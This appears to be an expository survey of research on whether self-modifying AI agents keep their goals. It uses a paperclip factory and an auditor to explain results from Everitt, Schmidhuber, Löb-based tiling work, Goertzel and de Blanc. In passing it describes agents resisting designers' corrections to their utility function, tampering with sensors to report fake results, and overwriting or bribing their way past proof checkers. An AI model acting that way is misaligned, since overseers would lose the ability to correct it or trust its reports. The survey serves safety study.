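The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, then every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by that function in every situation the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so adopting this policy would lower its expected total utility, and an optimal agent will choose something else. The same reasoning applies to each later change of policy.

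Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, for which not modifying themselves is one of many equally good options. Their theorem rules out harmful modifications by any optimal policy of a realistic agent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied similar models in 2011 and 2012, including value functions equivalent to those of realistic agents and a model in which the environment can change the agent.

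### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about what later versions do, and it allows the utility function to change. Suppose version A will never have to choose between flimsy clips and a gamble whose chance of usable clips lies between 40 and 60 per cent. It then loses nothing by changing its scores from 10, 4 and 0 to 10, 6 and 0. Version B would make the same choices as version A as long as it never faced such a gamble, but it would fail the rescaling test. If the company later sold version B to a factory with a less reliable process, the new scores could lead to different choices. Even with proof that version A was a realistic agent, the auditor would still need to read version B's function.

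The theorem also does not cover changes to the sensor data. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau modelled that kind of tampering separately.

Goal preservation can also be unwelcome. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. An agent that is supposed to learn its values by changing its utility function as it gathers evidence has a similar problem, because its first function gives it a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Bostrom's agent with the envelope avoids this problem because its value criterion stays fixed.

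The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The agent must optimise perfectly and know what its modifications will do. Its utility function must not reward or punish self-modification as such, and its percepts must not depend on how it has modified itself. The agent may make any change at any time, but this strengthens the result, since an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong.

The assumption about percepts fails when others can see the agent's goal. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström have argued that an agent whose utility function is at least partly observable may have reason to change it to bargain or cooperate better. As an example of Bostrom's promise-keeping exception, suppose a supplier can read version A's code and refuses to sell it wire on credit, because a pure paperclip maximiser would break the contract whenever that produced more clips. Version A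 expects to make 300 clips without credit. If it added to its utility function a large penalty for breaking promises, the supplier would deliver and version A would make 900 clips, so the change is worth making by the standard of its original function.

This is consistent with the reasoning behind goal preservation, since version A still judges the future by its present goal. The conclusion that version A will keep that goal fails because keeping it is no longer the best way to achieve it. Version B has a different goal by the rescaling test, since it would give up some paperclips to keep a promise. The owner might prefer version B, but an auditor should still report the change.

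### Agents that optimise imperfectly

Real systems do not optimise perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the model of Everitt and colleagues but gives the agent one of four defects. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. In each case, a parameter such as ε (epsilon) limits the size of the error.

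For the last three defects, modifying itself doesn't increase the most value the agent can lose, and that limit doesn't grow with time. For example, an agent with a wrong utility function can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It still makes the best choices according to that function, so it has no reason to adopt a successor that is worse by the same standard.

Imperfect optimisation is more dangerous. After t steps, the worst-case loss for such an agent is

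loss = the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss t − 1 steps in the future counts today for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its full value, so an agent that tolerates errors worth up to ε today might accept a successor that will lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, that loss is about 0.03 at step 10 and 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches the limit of 10, the most the agent can lose. At that point an agent that started out almost perfect may be doing nothing for its original goal. The loss grows faster if the agent discounts the future more heavily.

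Tětek and colleagues show that some agents could perform this badly, to within a constant factor, but they don't claim that every agent would. Their model limits the size of each error but doesn't specify how likely large errors are. It also lets the agent modify itself without limit and includes no human operators who could correct it along the way.

The size of the problem depends on whose viewpoint we take. The exponential loss is measured at step t, without discounting it back to the start. From the first version's viewpoint, the loss is never more than ε, so nothing has gone badly wrong. But the later loss matters to a factory owner who will still want paperclips in ten years. As with any long chain of versions, comparing each one with version 1 would supply the correction missing from the model. It would also help if the machine discounted the future no more steeply than the owner does.

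### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, attack the argument for goal preservation at its root. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The argument is supposed to rely only on means-rationality, but they deny that means-rationality forbids an agent to abandon its goal. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

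1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, it cannot yet have failed to achieve that goal because of abandoning it.
3. After it abandons the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means to that goal.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

The obvious reply is that the agent goes wrong when it decides to give up the goal. The online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes this reply, with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button.

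Southan and colleagues accept that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures now that it will lack the means it needs later. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic replies that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not the agent ever fails at a goal it still has. Keeping her goal is one of the means Marian needs.

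The critic seems to be right about Marian, even on a reading of means-rationality that favors Southan and colleagues. Many philosophers hold that means-rationality prohibits only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending that means. An agent can avoid this combination by dropping the end. But Marian keeps her end through the first day and lets it lapse overnight, so she has the prohibited combination while she decides about the button. A machine that selects its next utility function is in the same position, because its present function governs the choice and the new one takes over only afterwards.

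In another example from the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. A critic counts this as one failure, but Southan counts none, because Ronya "fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'"

If an agent tried to minimise failures on Southan's count, it would have a reason to drop its goals. Suppose Ronya has a one in ten chance of missing the cake even if she keeps her goal. Keeping it means 0.1 expected failures, while dropping it means none. Southan would reject this description of his view, since he says that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything and that he isn't predicting what agents will do. But an agent built to count this way probably wouldn't pursue any difficult goal for long. A paperclip utility function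 normally counts clips whether or not the agent still wants them.

Several commenters suspect that the argument applies only to myopic agents. Suppose two actions each make 10 paperclips at once, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only at the next step has no reason to prefer either action, but an agent that adds up paperclips over its lifetime has reason to prefer the one that leaves its goal unchanged. Southan replies that myopia doesn't matter, because his argument is about what it is to have a goal and doesn't depend on any particular utility function.

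One commenter adds that planning two steps ahead is usually, but not always, enough to make an agent keep its goal. A machine with the goal "make paperclips and don't kill anyone" could drop the second clause while it fetches materials, if no action available at the next step would make more paperclips by killing people. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues has the same gap. This case is more worrying than a change in the score of flimsy clips because the machine would behave perfectly until its situation changed.

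Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't require keeping it. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, though he thinks an argument for this needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make. His distinction between what helps achieve a goal and what rationality requires is fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, what an agent has reason to do can differ from what it would be rationally coherent for it to do. An agent might therefore have a good reason to keep a goal that it could coherently drop.

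*Instrumental Divergence* supports a weaker form of the original claim. In it, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were chosen at random, and finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom conjectured. Because this is only a bias, there can be exceptions, such as the machine that needed wire on credit.

When the goal is a written utility function, an auditor can largely settle the dispute by checking in the code which function the planner uses to score the years after a change. If it uses the present function for all of them, version A will count the paperclips it stands to lose, regardless of how philosophers resolve Marian's case. If it uses whichever function will be in force at the time, the agent is hedonistic and the owner should expect it to change its goal. The auditor also has to check that the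 planner accounts for what the changed machine would do, since an agent that ignores this could lose its goal by accident.

### The same function over different outcomes

The rescaling test compares the numbers that both versions' utility functions assign to outcomes, so it assumes that the functions are about the same outcomes. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the functions score histories of actions and percepts. A percept is only a signal, and its meaning depends on the sensor that produced it.

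Suppose version A's function gives 10 points when the inspection station sends code 7, 4 points for code 3 and nothing for code 0. The station pulls on every clip and sends code 7 if the clip holds. During the rewrite, version B replaces the station with a cheaper camera that sends code 7 for anything shaped like a paperclip. The text of the function is unchanged, and applying the test to the codes gives a perfect match, with a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0.

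The test gives a different result when applied to the clips themselves. Version A gave usable clips 10, flimsy clips 4 and no clips 0, while version B gives them 10, 10 and 0. No positive rescaling turns the first set into the second. As with the copied "is_paperclip" instruction, unchanged code does not guarantee an unchanged goal. The auditor should therefore run the physical samples from the reference test through both versions' sensors and compare the scores.

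The rescaling test works only if both versions divide the world into the same outcomes. If version B's new model of the world distinguishes clips that will rust within a year from those that won't, version A's function has no separate numbers for the two. Somebody must decide how the new outcomes correspond to the old ones before applying the test.

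## Proving that a successor will pursue the same goal

An owner who wants more than a comparison of two utility functions could require a proof before version A becomes version B. Version A would have to prove, from stated assumptions, that the change serves its goal of making paperclips. Even if the proof is correct, an auditor can still be unsure whether version B has the same goal.

### The Gödel machine

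Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One deals with the world, for instance by running a factory, and may start out doing this badly. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them, and carries out a rewrite once it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

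expected utility of switching now > expected utility of not switching and continuing to search

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose version A has 100 days left and makes 1,000 clips a day. It finds a rewrite that takes a day to install and doubles production, but deletes the proof searcher to free memory. Switching would yield 99 × 2,000 = 198,000 clips. If ten more days of searching would turn up a rewrite that triples production and also takes a day to install, waiting would yield 10 × 1,000 + 89 × 3,000 = 277,000. In that case the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its initial search method. The comparison also covers every later rewrite the present one makes possible.

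However, the target theorem is about utility and doesn't require the goal to stay the same. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. If version A could prove that a penalty for breaking promises would yield more clips by getting it wire on credit, it could adopt the penalty. Version B would then have a different goal. In a variant of the design, the machine may make any change that it can prove is no worse. Version A could then alter its score for flimsy clips if it could prove that it would never face a choice where the score mattered.

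A Gödel machine also has to pass up every improvement whose value it can't prove with the axioms, time and memory it has. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often accept an upgrade because it has done well in trials, and some recent self-improving agents use testing instead of proof.

### Proofs that the parent has not seen

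A successor worth building will probably find plans that its parent never thought of. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how a parent could approve such a successor by proof. They called the agents they were looking for "tiling" agents, because the design should repeat from one generation to the next as tiles repeat across a floor. For the factory, the problem is as follows:

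1. Version B takes an action only if it has proved, in some formal theory T, that the action satisfies the goal G.
2. Version A can confirm this by reading version B's design. For example, it may find that the motors start only when a checker has received a valid proof.
3. So version A can prove that, for every action version B takes, T proves that the action satisfies G.
4. But what version A needs to prove is that every action version B takes satisfies G.

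To get from the third line to the fourth, version A must be able to prove that whatever T proves about such actions is true. If version A also reasons in T, T has to prove its own soundness.

Version A can't avoid this by working out each of version B's future actions and proving that it satisfies G. If it could, version B would hardly be more intelligent than version A. The requirement that a parent reason about its successor only in general terms is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and such reasoning is called Vingean reflection. A Gödel machine seems to face the same problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on proofs the machine hasn't found yet.

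In the reference entry *tiling agents*, the question is how an agent can trust its descendants to keep goals similar to its own. The proof would establish the narrower claim that their actions satisfy G.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem that blocks this step in 1955. It applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic, because such a theory can encode statements about its own proofs as statements about numbers. In words, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. With □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves", this is:

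If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The derivation uses three facts about T. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves it. T can prove that if it proves an implication and the first half of that implication, it proves the second half. T can also prove that whenever it proves a sentence, it proves that it does so. The derivation starts from a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T:

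1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T proves line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, which is the assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □L, because T has now proved L.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Suppose φ says that melting the stock will produce more paperclips. If T could prove its own soundness for every sentence, it would prove both φ and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory can prove its soundness only for sentences that it already proves. Version A would therefore have to prove for itself that each plan was good before it could rely on version B's proof, which the Vingean principle rules out.

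An engineer designing a repair can easily overlook Löb's theorem. The engineer might define an action as approved if it is safe or if T proves that it is approved. Under this definition, T proving that an action is approved is enough to make it approved, so Löb's theorem implies that T proves every action to be approved, including the dangerous ones.

None of this is evidence that version B would do anything wrong. A human auditor can assume that T is sound, or prove it in a stronger theory, and approve version B on that basis. The auditor then relies on the stronger theory's own axioms, which that theory can't prove sound either, but anyone who uses proofs has to rely on some axioms.

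### What the logical workarounds give up

The simplest way around the theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉. After ten generations, the successor reasons in T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next one. Starting with an infinite ordinal number as the index doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

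Each generation would also be able to prove less mathematics than the one before. For example, logicians study a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones after every cut. The theory one level above ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player beats every hydra, while ordinary arithmetic can prove this for any particular hydra but not for all of them.

The trust can also run in the other direction, with T₀ asserting that T₁ is sound, T₁ that T₂ is sound, and so on without end. Without further conditions, T₀ is inconsistent, because it can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one, and so derive its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by having theory number n assert the soundness of the next theory only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The theories can check this condition for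 any given n, but they can't prove it for all n at once. If set theory is consistent, so are the theories, and an agent can go on approving successors of equal strength. But T₀ now proves that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes, so most owners would not want to rely on an agent that reasons with T₀.

A third approach uses an unknown number κ (kappa). Each theory includes the assumption that, if κ is above zero, its own proofs are sound when κ is reduced by one in the conclusion. If version B proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, version A can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. From outside, we can take κ to be as large as we like, so the number of generations has no fixed limit. But the agent can't prove that κ is above zero, and nobody has clearly explained what κ should mean to it.

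### Expected utility instead of proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). By their definition, one version of an agent trusts a later version if the earlier one would not prefer to modify the later one, given the opportunity. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself.

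Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that reasons only from its present situation will refuse once it sees heads, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself to become one that pays. The rewrite would change how it makes decisions but not its goal of getting money. An updateless agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, because it already pays.

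The first theorem of Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. They assume that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Then, for any plan that includes self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already decided everything does not have to trust a later version's judgement.

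Another version of the theory chooses one action at a time, but an agent that uses it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press either a green or a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red the other time, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is $2, so it presses red. It might then want to rewrite itself so that it chooses both presses together.

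Demski and colleagues prove that this second kind of agent also has no reason to modify itself, under assumptions that exclude such failures. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must know the rule by which it makes decisions. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have chosen it, and concede that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

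*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the agent's expectation is slightly wrong. The error carries over to the result without growing, so a self-modification could look better than making no change by at most the size of the error. The problem goes away only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all the modifications it might consider, and the argument does not guarantee this.

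Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice. They suggest how to extend them to agents with limited computing power, but have not proved that the extension works. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that version A has no reason to prefer a rewrite. Version A could still rewrite itself if it were indifferent, and an auditor would then have to compare the two goals by other means.

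### Changes that carry their own proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) instead proposes letting a person, a language model or a search program suggest a change to a running system, provided the suggestion comes with evidence, such as a proof, that the change meets a stated policy. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change, so nobody has to trust whoever suggested it.

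Amin built an example around an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can modify its own rule for applying functions. The policy allows only conservative extensions, which add new behaviour without disturbing what already worked. The gate admits a change that makes the interpreter treat a list starting with a number as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof could show that it preserves the old results.

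A policy like this for goals would resemble the test for refinement, which allows new rankings but no reversals. Like that test, it would accept either of two refinements that conflict with each other. Amin does not apply the method to goals. To do so, somebody would first have to state the old goal precisely enough for a gate to check.

Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle here because the gate checks each proof when it arrives and doesn't rely on proofs that nobody has written yet. However, the gate has to stay in place for every later version. In Amin's design, the gate's policy can change, but only through another gate one level up. A system might prove that a new gate accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but if it reasons in the same theory that the gates use, it still can't prove that everything they accept is true.

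All this assumes that the system can't alter the gate in any other way. If version A can write directly to the checker's memory, it can install a checker that accepts everything. Write access to the axioms, the stored photographs in a sorting test or the log of past results would also let it undermine the checks that rely on them. An auditor should therefore find out who or what can edit the checks before reading any proof that passed them.

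### Limits on how fast a goal can change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that anyone could protect such checks from a very capable system. He expects its adaptable parts to work around the fixed ones, and thinks it could ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change what it couldn't change itself. He offers no experiments, but his worry about others' involvement seems reasonable, since somebody has to maintain the checks.

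His alternative is to give the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. One aim he describes is goal stability, in which the system keeps its top-level goals as it modifies itself. The other is moderated goal evolution, in which the goals may keep changing indefinitely, but only at a modest pace.

For goal stability, let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, let N be a fixed interval and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal is to ensure that

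d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), for some c less than 1.

Each change must be less than c times the size of the one before, where c is a fixed number below 1. If the first change has size 8 and c is 0.5, the following changes are smaller than 4, 2 and 1, and the total stays below 16. With c at 0.9, the total could approach 80. The formula doesn't limit the first change, which could already have turned a paperclip goal into a thumbtack goal.

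Goertzel lists several conditions for this to work. The system has to put enough effort into the metagoal, and outside disturbances must not be too strong, even rarely. The distance measure has to capture the differences that matter, or the goals could drift in ways it doesn't detect. The system also must not have several stable states it could jump between. Even if these conditions hold, he expects the goals to keep fluctuating slightly.

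Goertzel's argument relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If a process always brings any two starting points closer together by a fixed factor, repeating it leads from every starting point to the same end point. Goertzel argues that the metagoal makes the system's development behave like this on average. But the metagoal requires only that each system's own changes get smaller. Two machines could both meet that requirement while one settled on making paperclips and the other on making thumbtacks. If the theorem did apply, both machines would end up with the same range of likely goals. Version A's original goal would then make no difference in the long run, even though the owner wants later versions to keep it.

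For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel gives two methods. In one, the system estimates how much its goals could plausibly have varied over a period, and brings this figure closer to a target step by step. In the other, it limits each change to a size k and searches widely for acceptable self-modifications, perhaps by simulating variants of itself. The second method has three further conditions:

- The system's likely future states stay within a limited range of possibilities.
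- A mixture of two workable states is usually workable too.
- Small differences in the system's past usually lead to only small differences later.

Goertzel sketches an argument that the system's overall pattern of behaviour would then become roughly steady, but does not fully prove it. After 1,000 intervals, the system's goals could still be 1,000k from where they began. This might suit an owner who is willing to let the goal change and mainly wants time to object.

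### Whether anything has to stay fixed

Goertzel also considers a system that can revise its distance measure. He analyses it using a second measure, which never changes and which the system doesn't use. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that something like this is always necessary, because we can say that a system has changed, rather than been replaced by another, only if we hold something fixed. Perrier calls what we hold fixed a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. If a system can edit its own test of sameness, it can edit the supplement too. Perrier concludes that such a system remains the same system only relative to whatever somebody chooses to hold fixed.

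He represents a system's state as a vector, which we can think of as a list of numbers, and treats rewrites and tests as operations on it. A rewrite preserves what a test picks out if the two operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. Suppose the list is (3, 5), where 3 is a goal setting and 5 is a speed setting, and the test keeps the goal setting and replaces the other number with zero. A rewrite that doubles the speed commutes with this test, because both orders give (3, 0). A rewrite that swaps the two settings doesn't commute with it, because testing first gives (0, 3) and swapping first gives (5, 0).

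Perrier counts a system as strongly self-modifying if its rewrite fails to commute with every one of the parts into which the system divides itself. He shows that the rewrite then usually fails to commute with the system's description of itself too, because that description is built from the same parts. For identity to hold unconditionally, the rewrite, the division into parts and the self-description would all have to preserve the same portion of the state, and that portion could be neither empty nor the whole state.

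The argument depends heavily on this way of representing a system. A rewrite that commutes with the test preserves the boundary between the goal setting and everything else, but it can still change the goal. For example, changing the goal setting from 3 to −3 commutes with the test, since both orders give (−3, 0). If positive numbers mean making paperclips and negative numbers mean destroying them, this rewrite passes the test even though it reverses the machine's goal.

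The conclusion also has exceptions. Suppose a system has four parts and describes itself only by labelling them, and a rewrite swaps the first part with the second and the third with the fourth. No single part stays where it was, so this is strong self-modification. But the rewrite preserves the first two parts as a pair, which is enough for unconditional identity under Perrier's definition. He says only that such identity is unavailable "in general", which allows exceptions, but this one is easy to construct.

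Even if version A can edit its test of sameness, the test can still be used to compare the versions before and after a particular rewrite, provided that A leaves the test unchanged during that rewrite. On the relational model, a continuous line of descent might also connect two versions that have no part in common.

Perrier's point is more convincing as a warning against letting a system certify itself. He notes that people supply the continuity of ordinary software from outside, through source control and institutional records. A copy of version A that version B can't alter would give an auditor the same continuity, even if nothing inside the machine had stayed fixed.

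### A proof about a formula

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and version A proved that every action version B took would satisfy G, G is a formula, and only further assumptions connect it with paperclips. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility function adds up expected future rewards, and each reward is a number the system receives as input. A proof that version B will receive more reward is a proof about paperclips only if the axioms correctly describe where the rewards come from.

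Version A's axioms might state that the inspection station sends code 7 only when a clip has held under a pull. Given that axiom, a proof that version B will receive a million code 7s also proves that it will make a million usable clips. If the cheaper camera that responds only to shape replaces the station, the axiom becomes false, although the proof is still valid. An auditor should list the axioms that connect the formula to physical objects and test each one with samples after the rewrite.

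This works as long as version B still describes the factory in terms of clips, stations and pulls. If its new model of the world contains only atoms and the forces between them, "clip" may no longer correspond to anything in the model. Version B could then keep every symbol of G but have no settled way to apply it until somebody decided which arrangements of atoms count as clips.

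## Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learns classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility function has nothing to apply to, and the agent can't plan until the function has been translated. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

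A designer can avoid the crisis by making utility depend only on sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever model the agent uses to explain them. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, maximises the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for the changes people want, and an agent may try to manipulate the readings instead. The paperclip counter with an open port had the same weakness.

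### Mapping new states onto old ones

De Blanc works with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state whose probability depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the resulting state.

To carry the goal over, he looks for a map φ (phi) that assigns each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or spreads it over several with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then an average over old states t:

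new utility of s = sum over t of (probability that φ takes s to t) × (old utility of t)

The map φ must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match models with the same structure perfectly, and models with nearly the same structure nearly perfectly.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, from the old model to the new one, so that each model can simulate the other. For example, to predict an action's result in the new model, the agent could translate its present state into the old model, work out what the action does there, and translate the answer back. That answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor signals. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks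 for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It settled on several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

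| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is what de Blanc thought most plausible. He also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the ends, but the middle of the five locations comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result. The loss is harmless here because only the right end has nonzero utility.

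### What the map leaves out

The quantity that de Blanc minimises does not include the utility function. Suppose a sealed box contains either paperclips or thumbtacks, a button swaps one for the other, and no sensor shows which is inside. Version B adopts a new model that has two states connected by the button in the same way, and correctly estimates that the box contains paperclips. The total mismatch is zero whether the new paperclip state is matched to the old paperclip state or to the old thumbtack state, because the calculation ignores the states' names. Under the second map, an agent that wanted paperclips would value the new thumbtack state, so it would press the button and get thumbtacks.

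De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, so it would not cover a rewrite that replaced the factory's inspection station with a camera.

Colthurst (2013) accepts that the method gives every new state a number, but doubts that the number reflects what the agent wants. In his example, an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 wants to reach the high end, and learns that there are really 100 positions. If φ rounds each new position down to an old one, positions 10 to 19 all score 1 and position 20 scores 2, so the agent would see no benefit in moving from 10 to 19. A reply to Colthurst points out that φ can be probabilistic, which would smooth the steps. For instance, if the old corridor's locations had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle location would score about 1.5.

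Colthurst would instead require only that the average utility of the new states corresponding to an old state equal the old state's utility. Many utility functions meet this condition, and the agent would choose among them by "meta-preferences", such as a preference for functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. He adds that supplying good meta-preferences is the designer's job.

### One old kind, two new ones

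A simpler change can raise the same problem. Suppose version A's model has a single category, "clip", and its utility function scores each clip 1. Version B's model separates rigid clips from flimsy ones that snap on first use. In every batch version A chose between, 70 per cent of the clips were rigid. Version B could now score both kinds 1, or score rigid clips 1 and flimsy ones 0. A batch of n clips scores n under the first rule and 0.7n under the second. For those batches, the two rules differ only by a constant factor, so they always lead to the same choice.

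Two factories then come up for sale. Factory X would make 100 clips, of which 50 are rigid, and factory Y would make 70, all rigid.

| | Factory X | Factory Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds score 1 | 100 | 70 | X |
| Only rigid clips score 1 | 50 | 70 | Y |

Version A's past choices don't show which rule is right. If a flimsy clip scores s, an old batch of n clips was worth n × (0.7 + 0.3s), so the larger batch was worth more whenever s was above about −2.33. The choices even fit a goal in which each flimsy clip cancels out two rigid ones. For the new decision, version B should choose X if s is above 0.4 and Y if it is below.

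De Blanc's method would give an answer, but the answer could depend on the factory's sensors. If the only sensor is a camera that detects a clip's shape, a flimsy clip looks like the old model's "clip", so φ would map it to "clip" and it would score 1. Suppose instead that the only sensor is a lamp that lights when a clip holds under a pull. The old model predicts that the lamp lights for 70 per cent of clips and never when there is no clip. The lamp never lights for a flimsy clip, so "no clip" predicts the signal better than "clip" does. If φ depended only on the sensor signals, it would map flimsy clips to "no clip" and they would score 0.

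Colthurst's condition allows both rules. If the average is weighted by how common each kind of clip was, it is 1 whether both kinds score 1 or rigid clips score 1.43 and flimsy ones score 0. A preference for smooth functions would probably favour equal scores, but that isn't evidence of what the owner wanted.

The earlier tests also disagree:

| Test | Both kinds score 1 | Only rigid clips score 1 |
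|---|---|---|
| Same reference, judged by what version A counted | Same goal | Different goal |
| Same role in all reasoning | Different goal | Different goal |
| Same core, if the core includes holding paper | Different goal | Same goal |
| Descent from version A's clip file | Linked | Linked |
| No settled ranking reversed | Passes | Depends on what version A had settled |
| Same function of holding paper | Fails | Passes |

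Frege's test shows that the two rules are different goals, because version B can want more clips without caring whether they are rigid. The test can't show which goal version A had, because version A never distinguished between them. Tracing the goal's descent doesn't settle this either, though the interests behind the file would probably favour rigid clips.

The result of the reversed-rankings test depends on how we describe version A's old preferences. Version A's function scores any 100 clips above any 70, so we could say that it had already ranked X above Y. But version A had never compared batches with different proportions of rigid clips, so we could also say that it had not yet ranked X and Y. Under the second description, both rules are refinements.

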